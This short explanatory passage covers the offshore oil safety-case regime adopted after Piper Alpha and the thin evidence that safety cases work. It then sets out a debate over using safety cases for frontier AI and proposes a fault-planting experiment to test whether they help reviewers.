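The best-known natural experiment followed the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators in 1992, and serious oil and gas leaks later became less common. But operators changed their equipment, management and inspections in the same years, so nobody can tell how much the safety cases contributed. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in 2011 that most publications on safety cases offered opinions or instructions, and very few tested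 whether safety cases worked.

Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases for frontier AI could harm developers' judgement, and would prefer that they focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers can use a proper safety case to decide which evidence to gather, starting early in development. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by planting faults in the evidence for an AI agent's safety, giving some reviewers the evidence alone and others the same evidence arranged as a safety case, and counting how many faults each group finds.
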